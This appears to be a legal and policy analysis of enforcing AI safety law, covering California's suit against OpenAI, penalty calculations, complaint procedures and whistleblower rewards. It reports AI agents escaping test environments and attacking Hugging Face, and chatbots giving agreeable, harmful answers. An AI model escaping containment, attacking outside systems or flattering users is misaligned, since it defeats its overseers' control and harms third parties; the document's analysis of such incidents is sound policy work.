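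A company is not usually excused because its competitors have the same failings. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though few other owners supplied them, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Other developers' practices could still matter to the nuisance claim. If none of them can reliably contain their agents, OpenAI can argue that it behaved as reasonably as the technology allowed. Bonta would then need to show that better containment was available or that OpenAI should have postponed the tests. If Anthropic or Google had a safeguard that would have stopped the agents, their engineers could be valuable witnesses.

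The lawsuit also has a political downside for California. According to the Los Angeles Times, the AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, so the attorney general probably didn't choose OpenAI as an easy target.

### Counting violations

Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He has named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, along with 100 "Does", placeholders that let him add other defendants later. As an illustration only, if the judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each named defendant, the total penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A single violation of SB 53 can carry a penalty of more than twice that amount.

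Other ways of counting give very different totals. In the last row of this table, the number of users is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whole testing practice | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each "attacker action" | 17,600 | $88 million |
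| Each user whom OpenAI misled | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California has no single rule for counting violations. Courts choose a measure that suits the kind of violation, and in deception cases they have often counted customers or misleading communications. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual communications, such as brochures, and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each.

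The deception claim could therefore lead to the largest penalty, though the hack is the more dramatic part of the complaint. To use the claim, the state would need to know how many people saw OpenAI's assurances, and OpenAI holds much of that information too. The judge could impose less than the full amount. The law requires the court to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty.

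The caption lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. It does not list damages, which normally compensate a plaintiff for losses, although some press accounts say that California wants them. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. That could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but he would have to show which profits came from unsafe testing of models that OpenAI may never have sold.

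An injunction would probably change more than any likely penalty. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), it would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. A court order with specific requirements would bind OpenAI to terms it could not revise by publishing a new document, as it can with its safety framework. If OpenAI intentionally violated an injunction against unfair competition, it could face penalties of up to $6,000 a day and punishment for contempt of court.

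The order would have to be precise enough to enforce. An order to "use adequate monitoring" would lead to another dispute over what "adequate" means. A requirement to block agents' internet access during a specified type of test would be easier to check, but it might quickly become outdated. A judge could also appoint an outside expert to inspect OpenAI's systems and report to the court, which would give the state regular evidence while the order lasted.

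### Florida, the chatbot cases and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT five months before California acted. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Suing Altman raises the pressure on him, but the state must prove that he was personally responsible for the alleged conduct.

Florida can seek its $10,000 penalty only for wilful violations. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that a violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which makes wilfulness easier to prove than it sounds. The same statute allows injunctions, and Florida later asked for one.

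Florida needed OpenAI's internal records much less to begin its case, because millions of people can see what ChatGPT says. According to PPC Land, the complaint cites an international study which found that chatbots including ChatGPT made errors or misrepresented news in about 45% of answers. It also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" around ten times as often as "no". These figures support an argument that ChatGPT is unreliable and too agreeable, but they don't show that it caused a particular person's injury. Florida also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings from experts inside the company, and OpenAI's internal records would be the best way to check that.

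By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over chatbots, the Associated Press reports. The states say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Users and bereaved families often have copies of the conversations, so these states can start with evidence that OpenAI does not control. But nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable record of its tests, and Bonta depended on the hack becoming public.

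An agency official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents from all of them at once, so its inquiry is better suited than a single lawsuit to testing OpenAI's claim that the whole industry has the same problem. The agency normally keeps what it receives confidential, and an inquiry can end without a public finding.

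### Whether the states can handle the evidence

The complaint lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office under his name. They can question witnesses and argue about documents, but few lawyers can tell from an agent's logs why it left a test environment.

METR's investigation of one incident involved about 1,300 transcripts. If every incident produced that many, 80 incidents would give California 104,000 transcripts to search. Many were probably much smaller, but the state would still need software to search the evidence. If it used the defendant's own model, as METR did, it would also need other checks.

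New York has a new AI enforcement unit, ASSET, and California is hiring technical staff. Technical staff are most useful early in a case, when they can help lawyers request the right logs before a company deletes them. They can also recognise incomplete answers. Outside experts can do some of this work, but many of the best qualified have worked for AI developers or depend on access to their models, which makes it easy for the other side to question their independence. States can also divide the work, as they often do in large consumer cases.

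Another proposal is a hotline for complaints about AI. Users could attach their conversations, which could help a state notice when many people report the same chatbot failure. The hotline would be less likely to reveal a failed test that only a few employees knew about, and those employees can already use California's whistleblower hotline. Without enough staff, investigators could miss a serious report among thousands of minor ones.

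### The threat of federal preemption

Congress can override state law (preemption). If it did so for AI, it could remove the legal duties that state enforcement depends on, even when the evidence is good.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision proposed for the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

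When Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court blocks them, but the new Congress could change this in 2027.

The effect on California's lawsuit would depend on the wording of the federal law. If Congress overrode only statutes written specifically for AI, California could lose SB 53 but keep its Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law. Bonta's choice of older laws may therefore protect his case. A broader clause that barred states from regulating how companies develop or test AI could defeat both of his claims.

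The injunction would be the part of the case most vulnerable to a new federal law. Courts are generally reluctant to apply a new statute to penalties for past conduct unless Congress clearly tells them to. But an injunction governs future conduct, so a judge would normally apply the law in force when deciding whether to grant it. If Congress overrode state control of AI testing before the judge ruled, California might still collect a penalty for what happened in 2026 but have no power to require safer tests.

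## Whether an authority must answer a complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because he thought the case was worth his office's time. Nobody could have forced him to sue, and someone who had earlier sent him evidence about OpenAI had no right to hear what he thought of it. American courts rarely interfere with an authority's discretion over enforcement. Some statutes, especially in Europe, limit that discretion, but they mostly require an authority to answer a complaint rather than to punish anyone.

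### Why authorities choose their cases

An authority usually hears of more violations than it can pursue. In the Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), Justice William Rehnquist listed what an agency must weigh: whether someone broke the law, whether pursuing this violation is the best use of its resources, whether it is likely to win, whether the action fits its wider policies, and whether it has enough resources to act at all. A judge who sees one complaint cannot easily compare it with the cases the agency would have to drop.

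Someone also has to be accountable for using the state's power to punish. Voters elect the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, and legislators control their budgets. A campaign group that could compel a lawsuit would spend public money and expose a company to penalties without answering to voters or legislators. But voters cannot judge a decision they don't know about, and the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the Midas Project's claim against OpenAI.

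California courts can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no choice, but they generally cannot tell the official how to use discretion. So a petition to make Bonta sue under SB 53 would almost certainly fail.

### Why federal courts will not order enforcement

In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the mother of a child born outside marriage wanted a Texas prosecutor to charge the father with failing to support the child. The prosecutor refused because Texas courts applied the statute only to the parents of legitimate children. The mother argued that this was unconstitutional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that she lacked standing. The missing payments injured her, but a conviction would only have jailed the father, and the majority thought it speculative that he would then pay. It added that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest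 in whether the state prosecutes someone else.

Justice Byron White replied in dissent that the threat of punishment plainly affects how people behave. The majority said in a footnote that Congress can still create a legal right whose violation gives a person standing, even if no injury would exist without the statute.

In *Heckler*, prisoners on death row told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that states were carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and asked it to intervene. The FDA declined. Federal law lets courts review most agency decisions, but not those "committed to agency discretion by law", and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume a refusal to enforce belongs in this category. Rehnquist reasoned that an agency that does nothing uses no force against anyone and gives a court no action to examine.

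Congress can overcome the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. Under a labour statute, for example, the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about a union election, and "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open what would happen in three other situations:

- an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it has no jurisdiction;
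- it deliberately adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities;
- its refusal violates someone's constitutional rights.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but wanted courts to review such refusals, while deferring to an agency's choices about its resources. He also pointed out that the FDA may have had a legal duty to explain its refusal. Most alternatives to the American rule rely on a duty to explain, which is much easier to meet than a duty to prosecute.

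In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to force the federal government to make more immigration arrests, even though they relied on a statute containing the word "shall." Texas and Louisiana had challenged guidelines that gave priority to arresting certain groups, such as suspected terrorists and dangerous criminals. The states argued that two statutes required more arrests, and a trial court found that the guidelines had raised their costs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the states lacked standing because federal courts have not traditionally ordered the government to arrest or prosecute more people. He did not decide whether the guidelines were legal.

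Kavanaugh said the answer might differ if Congress specifically authorised a defined group of injured people to sue and authorised courts to order enforcement, though he did not say such a law would be constitutional. It might also differ if the government wholly abandoned its duty to enforce, or if its policy granted legal benefits as well as withholding prosecution. He also left open claims by people contesting their own selective prosecution and challenges to policies on the continued detention of noncitizens, but neither would help someone who complains about an AI developer.

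Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues agreed that the states should lose, but for a different reason. They accepted that the states' costs were a real injury but concluded that Congress had barred lower courts from issuing the order the states needed. By that reasoning, which the majority did not adopt, a plaintiff with similar costs might succeed under a statute without such a bar.

A researcher who asks the FTC to investigate a developer and hears nothing has almost no chance of winning in court. The FTC Act leaves the decision with the agency, which is to bring a case only if it thinks doing so would be in the public interest. The researcher might do better to ask an agency for a new rule, because courts can review the denial of a rulemaking petition authorised by statute, which the Supreme Court distinguishes from a refusal to enforce.

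### Vehicle-defect petitions

American vehicle law lets the regulator decide whether to act on a complaint but requires it to give reasons if it declines. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, any interested person may petition the Secretary of Transportation to open a proceeding on a suspected safety defect, and the petition must state the facts that support it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles these petitions and has 120 days to grant or deny each one. If it grants the petition, it must begin the proceeding promptly. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons within 45 days in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Denial of petition*.

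NHTSA can deny a petition even when the evidence is good, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* allows it to consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning any resulting lawsuit.

In November 2025 NHTSA received a petition claiming that people in a 2022 Tesla Model 3 could not easily find the emergency door release if the car lost power. It denied the petition on 22 July 2026, after 240 days, twice the legal limit. NHTSA explained in its *ODI Resume* (2026) that it had found only one relevant complaint for about 179,000 cars, and that no existing standard covered the release's labelling or location. It had meanwhile granted a separate petition to begin writing a new standard. The petitioner did not get an investigation, but anyone can now examine the agency's reasons and object, for example, that one complaint may only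 mean that few owners have needed the release in an emergency.

Another petitioner waited much longer after asking NHTSA to recall every Tesla model produced since 2013. He thought drivers were more likely to press the wrong pedal in these cars (NHTSA, 2026). The agency opened its review in April 2023 and closed it in March 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

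A petition can also lead to enforcement. In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA for a recall of Jeep Grand Cherokees from model years 1993 to 2004, whose fuel tanks were behind the rear axle. The group had found 172 fatal crashes with fires in federal data (Center for Auto Safety, *Jeep Grand Cherokee Fuel Tank*). NHTSA granted the petition after almost 11 months and opened an investigation. In June 2013 it asked Chrysler, the manufacturer, to recall the cars (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). Chrysler announced a recall that month, but the group continued to dispute the company's claims about the danger (Center for Auto Safety, 2013).

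The petitioner usually cannot challenge a denial in court. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted that such denials fall under the *Heckler* presumption, citing a 1988 appeals court decision. A petitioner with standing may be able to get a court to order an overdue answer, because the deadline is mandatory, but not a different answer.

If California had a similar procedure, and someone had filed a petition when the Midas Project made its allegation in February 2026, Bonta would have had to decide on it by the end of June, before the Hugging Face hack. He might have rejected it, but the public would have known whether he doubted the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, lacked the staff to check it, or considered other cases more urgent.

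### British super-complaints

Britain gives some consumer groups a right to a public response. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, bodies designated by the government, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can send a "super-complaint" to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) if they think a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days, explaining what it will do, if anything, and why.

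On 28 September 2018 Citizens Advice complained to the CMA that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones for insurance, mortgages, savings, broadband and mobile phones. The CMA responded 82 days later, agreeing that there was a serious problem and making recommendations to other regulators and the government. From January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned insurers from quoting existing home and motor customers more at renewal than they would charge new ones. The ban came more than three years after the complaint, and the FCA was already examining insurance prices, so the ban cannot be attributed to the complaint alone.

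The CMA can keep to its deadline partly because so few groups are allowed to file complaints. A court can review its response for legal errors, although judges would give the CMA considerable freedom to set its priorities. The procedure suits market-wide problems better than a single company's violation. A British consumer group could use it to complain that AI companies routinely mislead customers about safety, but it would be a poor way to report one missed test. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar route to Ofcom, the communications regulator, for problems with the online services it regulates.

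### EU competition complaints

The European Commission must give some complainants reasons they can challenge in court. A person or company with a legitimate interest, such as a competitor or customer, may file a formal complaint that another business has broken EU competition law. If the Commission intends to reject the complaint, it must explain why and allow at least four weeks for a reply. If the complainant replies and the Commission still rejects the complaint, it must issue a formal decision, which the EU's General Court can annul.

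The Commission may still reject a complaint because the matter is not important enough to the EU, as the court that is now the General Court held in *Automec v Commission* (1992). However, it must first examine the facts and legal arguments carefully, and its reasons must be specific enough for a judge to review.

Independent watch repairers tested this right for 13 years. In 2004 their European association complained that luxury watchmakers refused to supply them with spare parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2008, mainly because it saw too little EU interest in pursuing the case. The General Court annulled that decision in 2010, finding errors in how the Commission had assessed the market. The Commission then opened an investigation but rejected the complaint again in 2014, and the court upheld that decision in 2017. The repairers got a more serious examination of their evidence,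 but the Commission never found against the watchmakers.

### GDPR complaints

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by giving complainants a remedy when an authority does nothing. People who believe a company has misused their personal data can complain to a national authority, which must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell them the outcome within a reasonable time. Under Article 78, they can sue the authority if it does not handle the complaint or does not tell them its progress or outcome within three months.

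Complainants can also challenge a binding decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges must review the substance of a decision on a complaint, not just whether the authority followed the right procedure. But a successful challenge may not lead to a penalty, because the court held in 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure if it is not necessary to fix the breach and ensure compliance. That case concerned a German savings bank whose employee had looked at a customer's data without permission.

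Suing an inactive authority can help get a complaint decided. In January 2019 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained that Spotify had not properly answered a request for personal data. The Swedish authority had still not decided the complaint in 2022, so noyb sued the authority in Stockholm, where the court ruled that the complainant was entitled to ask for a decision. In June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, or about €5 million. It had already been investigating Spotify, so it might have imposed the fine without the lawsuit.

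The remedy covers complaints about AI only when they concern personal data. Someone whose chatbot conversations leaked could use it, but a researcher who learned that a developer had skipped a test for biological weapons risk could not.

### When the European Commission does nothing

Article 78 does not help a complainant against the AI Office either, because the office is part of the Commission, which is not a national data protection authority. The complainant has to rely on the EU's general rules for suing its institutions, in Articles 263 and 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

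If a researcher reports a skipped risk assessment and the office does not reply, the researcher must formally call on the Commission to act before suing under Article 265. If the Commission does not "define its position" within two months, the researcher has another two months to sue. But a clear letter of refusal counts as defining its position, so the Commission can end the dispute over its silence without investigating.

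The researcher could then challenge the refusal under Article 263, but would probably fail because the Commission would address any order or fine to the developer. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, a private person normally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Since the 1963 Plaumann case, individual concern has required something that sets the person apart from everyone else, and expertise and worry about a model are not enough. The same requirement blocks many Article 265 cases, because a private person can demand only a measure that would have been addressed to them or concerned them directly and individually.

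A downstream provider has a better argument because Article 89 of the AI Act gives it a right to complain. In *Metro v Commission* (1977), the Court of Justice let a self-service wholesaler challenge a decision about its complaint under the competition rules of the time, partly because those rules entitled it to complain. A downstream provider could argue that its right deserves the same protection. The Commission could answer that competition law, unlike the AI Act, also requires it to make a formal decision on a complaint.

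Someone who cannot sue can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen, EU resident or organisation registered in the EU can complain for free, but they must contact the institution first. The Ombudsman can inspect the institution's files, propose a solution and make recommendations, but cannot overturn a decision or order the Commission to investigate a developer.

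The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not properly checking how Ireland enforced the GDPR against large technology companies. After the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission agreed in early 2023 to ask national authorities for regular updates on their large cross-border cases. The agreement gave the Commission better information about delays but did not require the Irish authority to decide any case.

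EU citizens have a treaty right to an answer when they write to an EU institution, and the Commission's code of conduct sets a normal limit of 15 working days. The answer can be brief, and it does not have to say whether the developer broke the law. If the Commission ignored a letter about a model, the European Ombudsman would be well suited to handle a complaint about the lack of reply.

### What the AI laws require

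The frontier AI laws give complainants far fewer rights than these older procedures do. The table covers an authority's duties to answer an individual complaint from outside the developer.

| Law | Must the authority acknowledge it? | Must it decide by a deadline? | Must it give reasons? | Must it publish the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | No | No | No | No; only anonymised, aggregated information each year |
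| **New York RAISE Act** | No | No | No | No |
| **EU AI Act, Article 85:** general complaints | No | No, but it must take complaints into account in its supervision | No | No |
| **EU AI Act, Article 89:** downstream providers | No | No | No | No |

In its instructions, the Commission promises complainants slightly more than the AI Act requires, such as a reference number. Whistleblowers who use the AI Office's separate tool also receive feedback on a timetable. The office may tell an employee only that it is still looking into the matter, but SB 53 doesn't entitle employees to even that much from the attorney general.

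### What a duty to answer would cost

Requiring an authority to answer complaints would make its neglect visible. If an attorney general had to admit that nobody in the office could interpret an AI agent's logs, legislators would have a reason to pay for technical staff. Repeated refusals could also reveal that an authority had stopped enforcing a law, which complainants currently have to infer from its silence.

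Complaints can quickly accumulate when an authority must answer them, as data protection authorities have found. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office received 41,661 data protection complaints in the year to March 2019, up from 21,019 the year before, after the GDPR took effect and drew attention to people's rights. Ireland's authority received 11,091 new cases in 2024 and resolved 10,510, so its backlog grew by 581. In interviews published by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights in 2024, staff at several authorities said that complaints left them too little time for investigations they chose themselves.

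An authority cannot easily turn away someone who files many complaints. Austria's data protection authority refused a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 similar ones in about 20 months, but in January 2025 the Court of Justice held that the number alone did not make his requests excessive and that the authority had to show he intended to abuse the system. Language models make repeated complaints a bigger problem for authorities, because anyone can now produce a plausible legal complaint in minutes.

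The number of staff needed depends mostly on how many people have a right to an answer. If a careful answer takes ten working days and an official works 220 days a year, 1,000 complaints would occupy about 45 officials, more than the 38 additional staff the EU announced for the AI Office in 2026. Twenty complaints would occupy one official for most of the year.

Complainants might also steer an authority toward the wrong cases. Outsiders depend on published documents, so they would mostly report developers that publish detailed safety frameworks and test results. A developer that discloses little would attract fewer complaints, even if its conduct were worse. If the authority had to answer every complaint, a developer could also file complaints to make investigators spend time on a rival.

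Answering a complaint can do harm. If an attorney general tells a complainant that an investigation is under way, the developer might learn of it before investigators have secured its records. A developer could also present a decision not to investigate as proof of innocence, even if the authority only lacked the staff.

The British model is the best starting point for AI safety, but the duty to answer should also cover violations by individual developers. A state could give a few expert groups a right to an answer within 120 days if they identify the legal duty at issue and attach their evidence. The authority could give brief reasons, state whether it had reached a view on the alleged violation, and delay publication while an investigation was secret. It could still decline to act. Employees should have a separate right to confidential feedback because a public answer could expose them.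 California's attorney general could adopt most of this as office policy without waiting for the legislature, but complainants would then have little recourse if the office stopped following it.

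## Rewards for informants and lawsuits on the government's behalf

An informant who cannot make an authority enforce the law may still have a financial reason to report, or a way to bring the case themselves. Under a reward programme, the informant sends a tip and receives a share of the penalty if the authority acts on it and wins. In a qui tam suit, the informant sues in the government's name and can usually continue if the government declines to take part. An attorney general can also permit a private person to sue in the state's name, mostly in disputes over charities and public offices. Lawyers call the person suing a relator in both kinds of suit, but in the second kind the relator needs permission to start and has no automatic right to a share of the money.

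The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois neither reward informants nor let them sue on the government's behalf. An informant who wants a reward for reporting an AI safety failure has to show that the failure also violated an older law, usually one that protects investors or public funds.

### Rewards from the Securities and Exchange Commission

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an informant must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC must then pay between 10 and 30% of the money it collects, divided among the informants if there are several.

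Information is original if it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC did not already have it. An employee who has read an internal test report can meet this condition, and so can an outsider who works out something new from public data. The informant must also come forward before the SEC or certain other bodies ask about the subject, so an engineer who waits for a subpoena cannot receive an award. Only individuals can claim, so a watchdog group cannot do so as an organisation. Compliance and internal audit staff generally qualify only if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally, or if investors face serious harm.

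The SEC normally pays the full 30% if it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and the informant did nothing wrong. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the 2025 financial year it reduced eight awards for delay, so an AI employee who waits for their shares to vest before reporting could receive less.

In the year to September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The year before, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. Much of the increase came from a single April payment of more than $50 million for a tip about misleading disclosures to investors, described in Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026). Without that payment, the average award was about $1.7 million.

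Few informants receive anything. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, suggests that the agency is still stingy despite the higher total. Future awards may also shrink, because the SEC obtained only $1.095 billion in monetary relief that year, which Legal 500 calls a historical low. Even a successful claim can be worthless if the defendant does not pay. In one 2025 case, the SEC approved an award but had collected no money to pay it.

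### False safety claims to investors

To bring a case over a dangerous model, the SEC would have to show that the developer misled investors about something that mattered to their decisions. The developer need not be publicly traded, because the ban on fraud also covers private sales of shares. In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the private shopping-app company Nate. It alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did so by hand.

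That case concerned what the technology could do, but the same law would cover a false claim about safety. Suppose a developer tells investors that its agents run only in isolated test environments, but its internal logs record them regularly reaching the internet. If an employee reported this and the SEC collected $20 million, the reward would be between $2 million and $6 million. The SEC's case would be much weaker if the developer had said only that it takes safety seriously, because courts usually consider such statements too vague to mislead investors. The developer might also argue that investors cared about revenue and not about test environments, but this is harder to argue now that California has sued OpenAI over an escape from a test environment.

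In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. An informant in either case would have received no reward, because the penalties were below the $1 million threshold.

### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement that is material to such a claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A violator owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

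A relator files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the company can see it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it for years while the department investigates. The department can then take over the case, leave it to the relator, settle it or ask the judge to dismiss it. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) explains that the relator receives 15 to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over and 25 to 30% if it does not, plus reasonable expenses and lawyers' fees.

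The seal lets investigators plan their requests before a developer learns that anyone has sued. But the relator has to keep the lawsuit secret, perhaps for years, while the developer continues to sell the model. The procedure is therefore a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to warn the public quickly.

In the year to September 2025, the latest with annual figures, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, the highest total in the Act's history, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, and the government opened 401 investigations. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) reports that more than $5.3 billion of the total came from whistleblowers' suits. The government may never receive all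 of the money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, among them $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson.

### False safety assurances in a federal contract

An AI developer could violate the Act by selling a model to a federal agency and falsely certifying that it had run a safety test the contract required. Breaking a promise in a public safety framework would not be enough, because the developer did not make that promise to obtain a federal payment.

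Cybersecurity cases show how this could work. Brian Markus, a former employee of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with the security requirements in its federal contracts. The government declined to take over his suit, but he continued it, and the company settled for $9 million during the trial in 2022. Markus received $2.61 million. In 2025 the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencing systems with insecure software. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

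A relator in an AI case could similarly argue that a missing safeguard test made the developer's invoices false even if the model never hurt anyone. Not having to show harm is a major advantage over SB 53's incident-reporting duty. Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is devoting more resources to cybersecurity compliance and military procurement fraud, so it may be receptive to such a case.

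The relator would still have to show that the test mattered to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. A developer could defend itself by showing that the agency knew about the missing test and kept using the model. California has its own False Claims Act for state money, which could cover a model sold to a California agency.

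### How large a penalty makes reporting worthwhile

A reward gives someone a financial reason to report only if it is likely to exceed what they lose by reporting. Let p be the chance that a report leads to a penalty, s the informant's share, P the penalty and L the informant's loss. On average, reporting pays if

p × s × P > L

Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares and future pay. That is plausible at an AI company, since Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost that much when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. If p is 0.2 and s is 0.3, P must exceed $33.3 million.

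SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If California paid informants 30% of it, the employee could expect an average of $60,000 (0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million), or 3% of the loss. The attorney general would have to prove 34 violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each before the expected reward exceeded the loss. A programme that copied the SEC's threshold would pay nothing for a single violation, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

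Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay 10 to 30% of the sanction, as the SEC does. Under SB 53 as it stands, that would produce at most $300,000 per violation, so a legislature that wanted to compensate well-paid AI staff would also have to raise the penalties or pay a fixed reward. The EU's AI Act has much larger fines, which could easily fund a reward, but it does not offer one. The False Claims Act offers a reward and can fund a large one, because it triples the government's loss. A loss of about $11.1 million would produce the required $33.3 million, and a relator who received 30% of that would get about $10 million.

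The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change from the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $33.3 million |
| The informant receives 10% instead of 30% | $100 million |
| The chance of a penalty is 5% instead of 20% | $133.3 million |
| The informant has only an even chance of losing the $2 million | $16.7 million |
| The reward arrives after five years, and the informant values future money 5% less for each year of delay | $42.5 million |

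The formula also leaves out the motives of people who would report without a reward. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their 30 cases, while money played a part in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. A reward may matter to people with moral motives mainly because it helps them afford to report. But reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57% of the sample, and someone who fears this may want compensation well above the average loss before taking the risk. Protection against retaliation reduces L, so it can be as useful as a larger reward.

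The formula treats p and P as independent, although an attorney general is more likely to pursue a case with a large penalty and the developer will spend more to defeat it. The informant's own evidence also affects p, and a lawyer who works for a share of the reward will take part of s. Perhaps the most important omission for AI safety is that some remedies involve no money. If a report led a judge to order better containment of AI agents but no penalty, the public might benefit greatly, but the informant would receive nothing.

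### New York City's proposal

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills that had not yet become law. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that one proposal would let whistleblowers receive a share of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, from the local outlet Shore News Network, gives the share as 25%. It says any member of the public could complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about a violation of the city's AI rules, and could receive the reward if the city recovered money as a result.

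Another bill in the package would ban certain AI models from the city unless they had passed an outside review and had a shutdown control. Its maximum penalty is $25,000 per instance, so the complainant would receive at most $6,250 for each. For the employee with $2 million to lose and a 20% chance of success to break even, the city would have to collect $40 million, or 1,600 maximum penalties. The proposal would do more to encourage complaints from customers and researchers, who risk less by reporting than employees do.

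New York City pays members of the public 25% of some fines for reporting idling trucks, which anyone on the street can film, and it now receives tens of thousands of these complaints a year. A similar reward for reporting AI developers would probably produce many complaints about visible problems, such as a chatbot without a required notice, and few about tests inside a developer's offices.

### California's Private Attorneys General Act

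The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets California employees seek civil penalties on the state's behalf for Labor Code violations. Legislators passed it in 2003 because the state had too few inspectors to enforce its employment laws. Attorneys general may soon have a similar shortage of staff to enforce AI laws.

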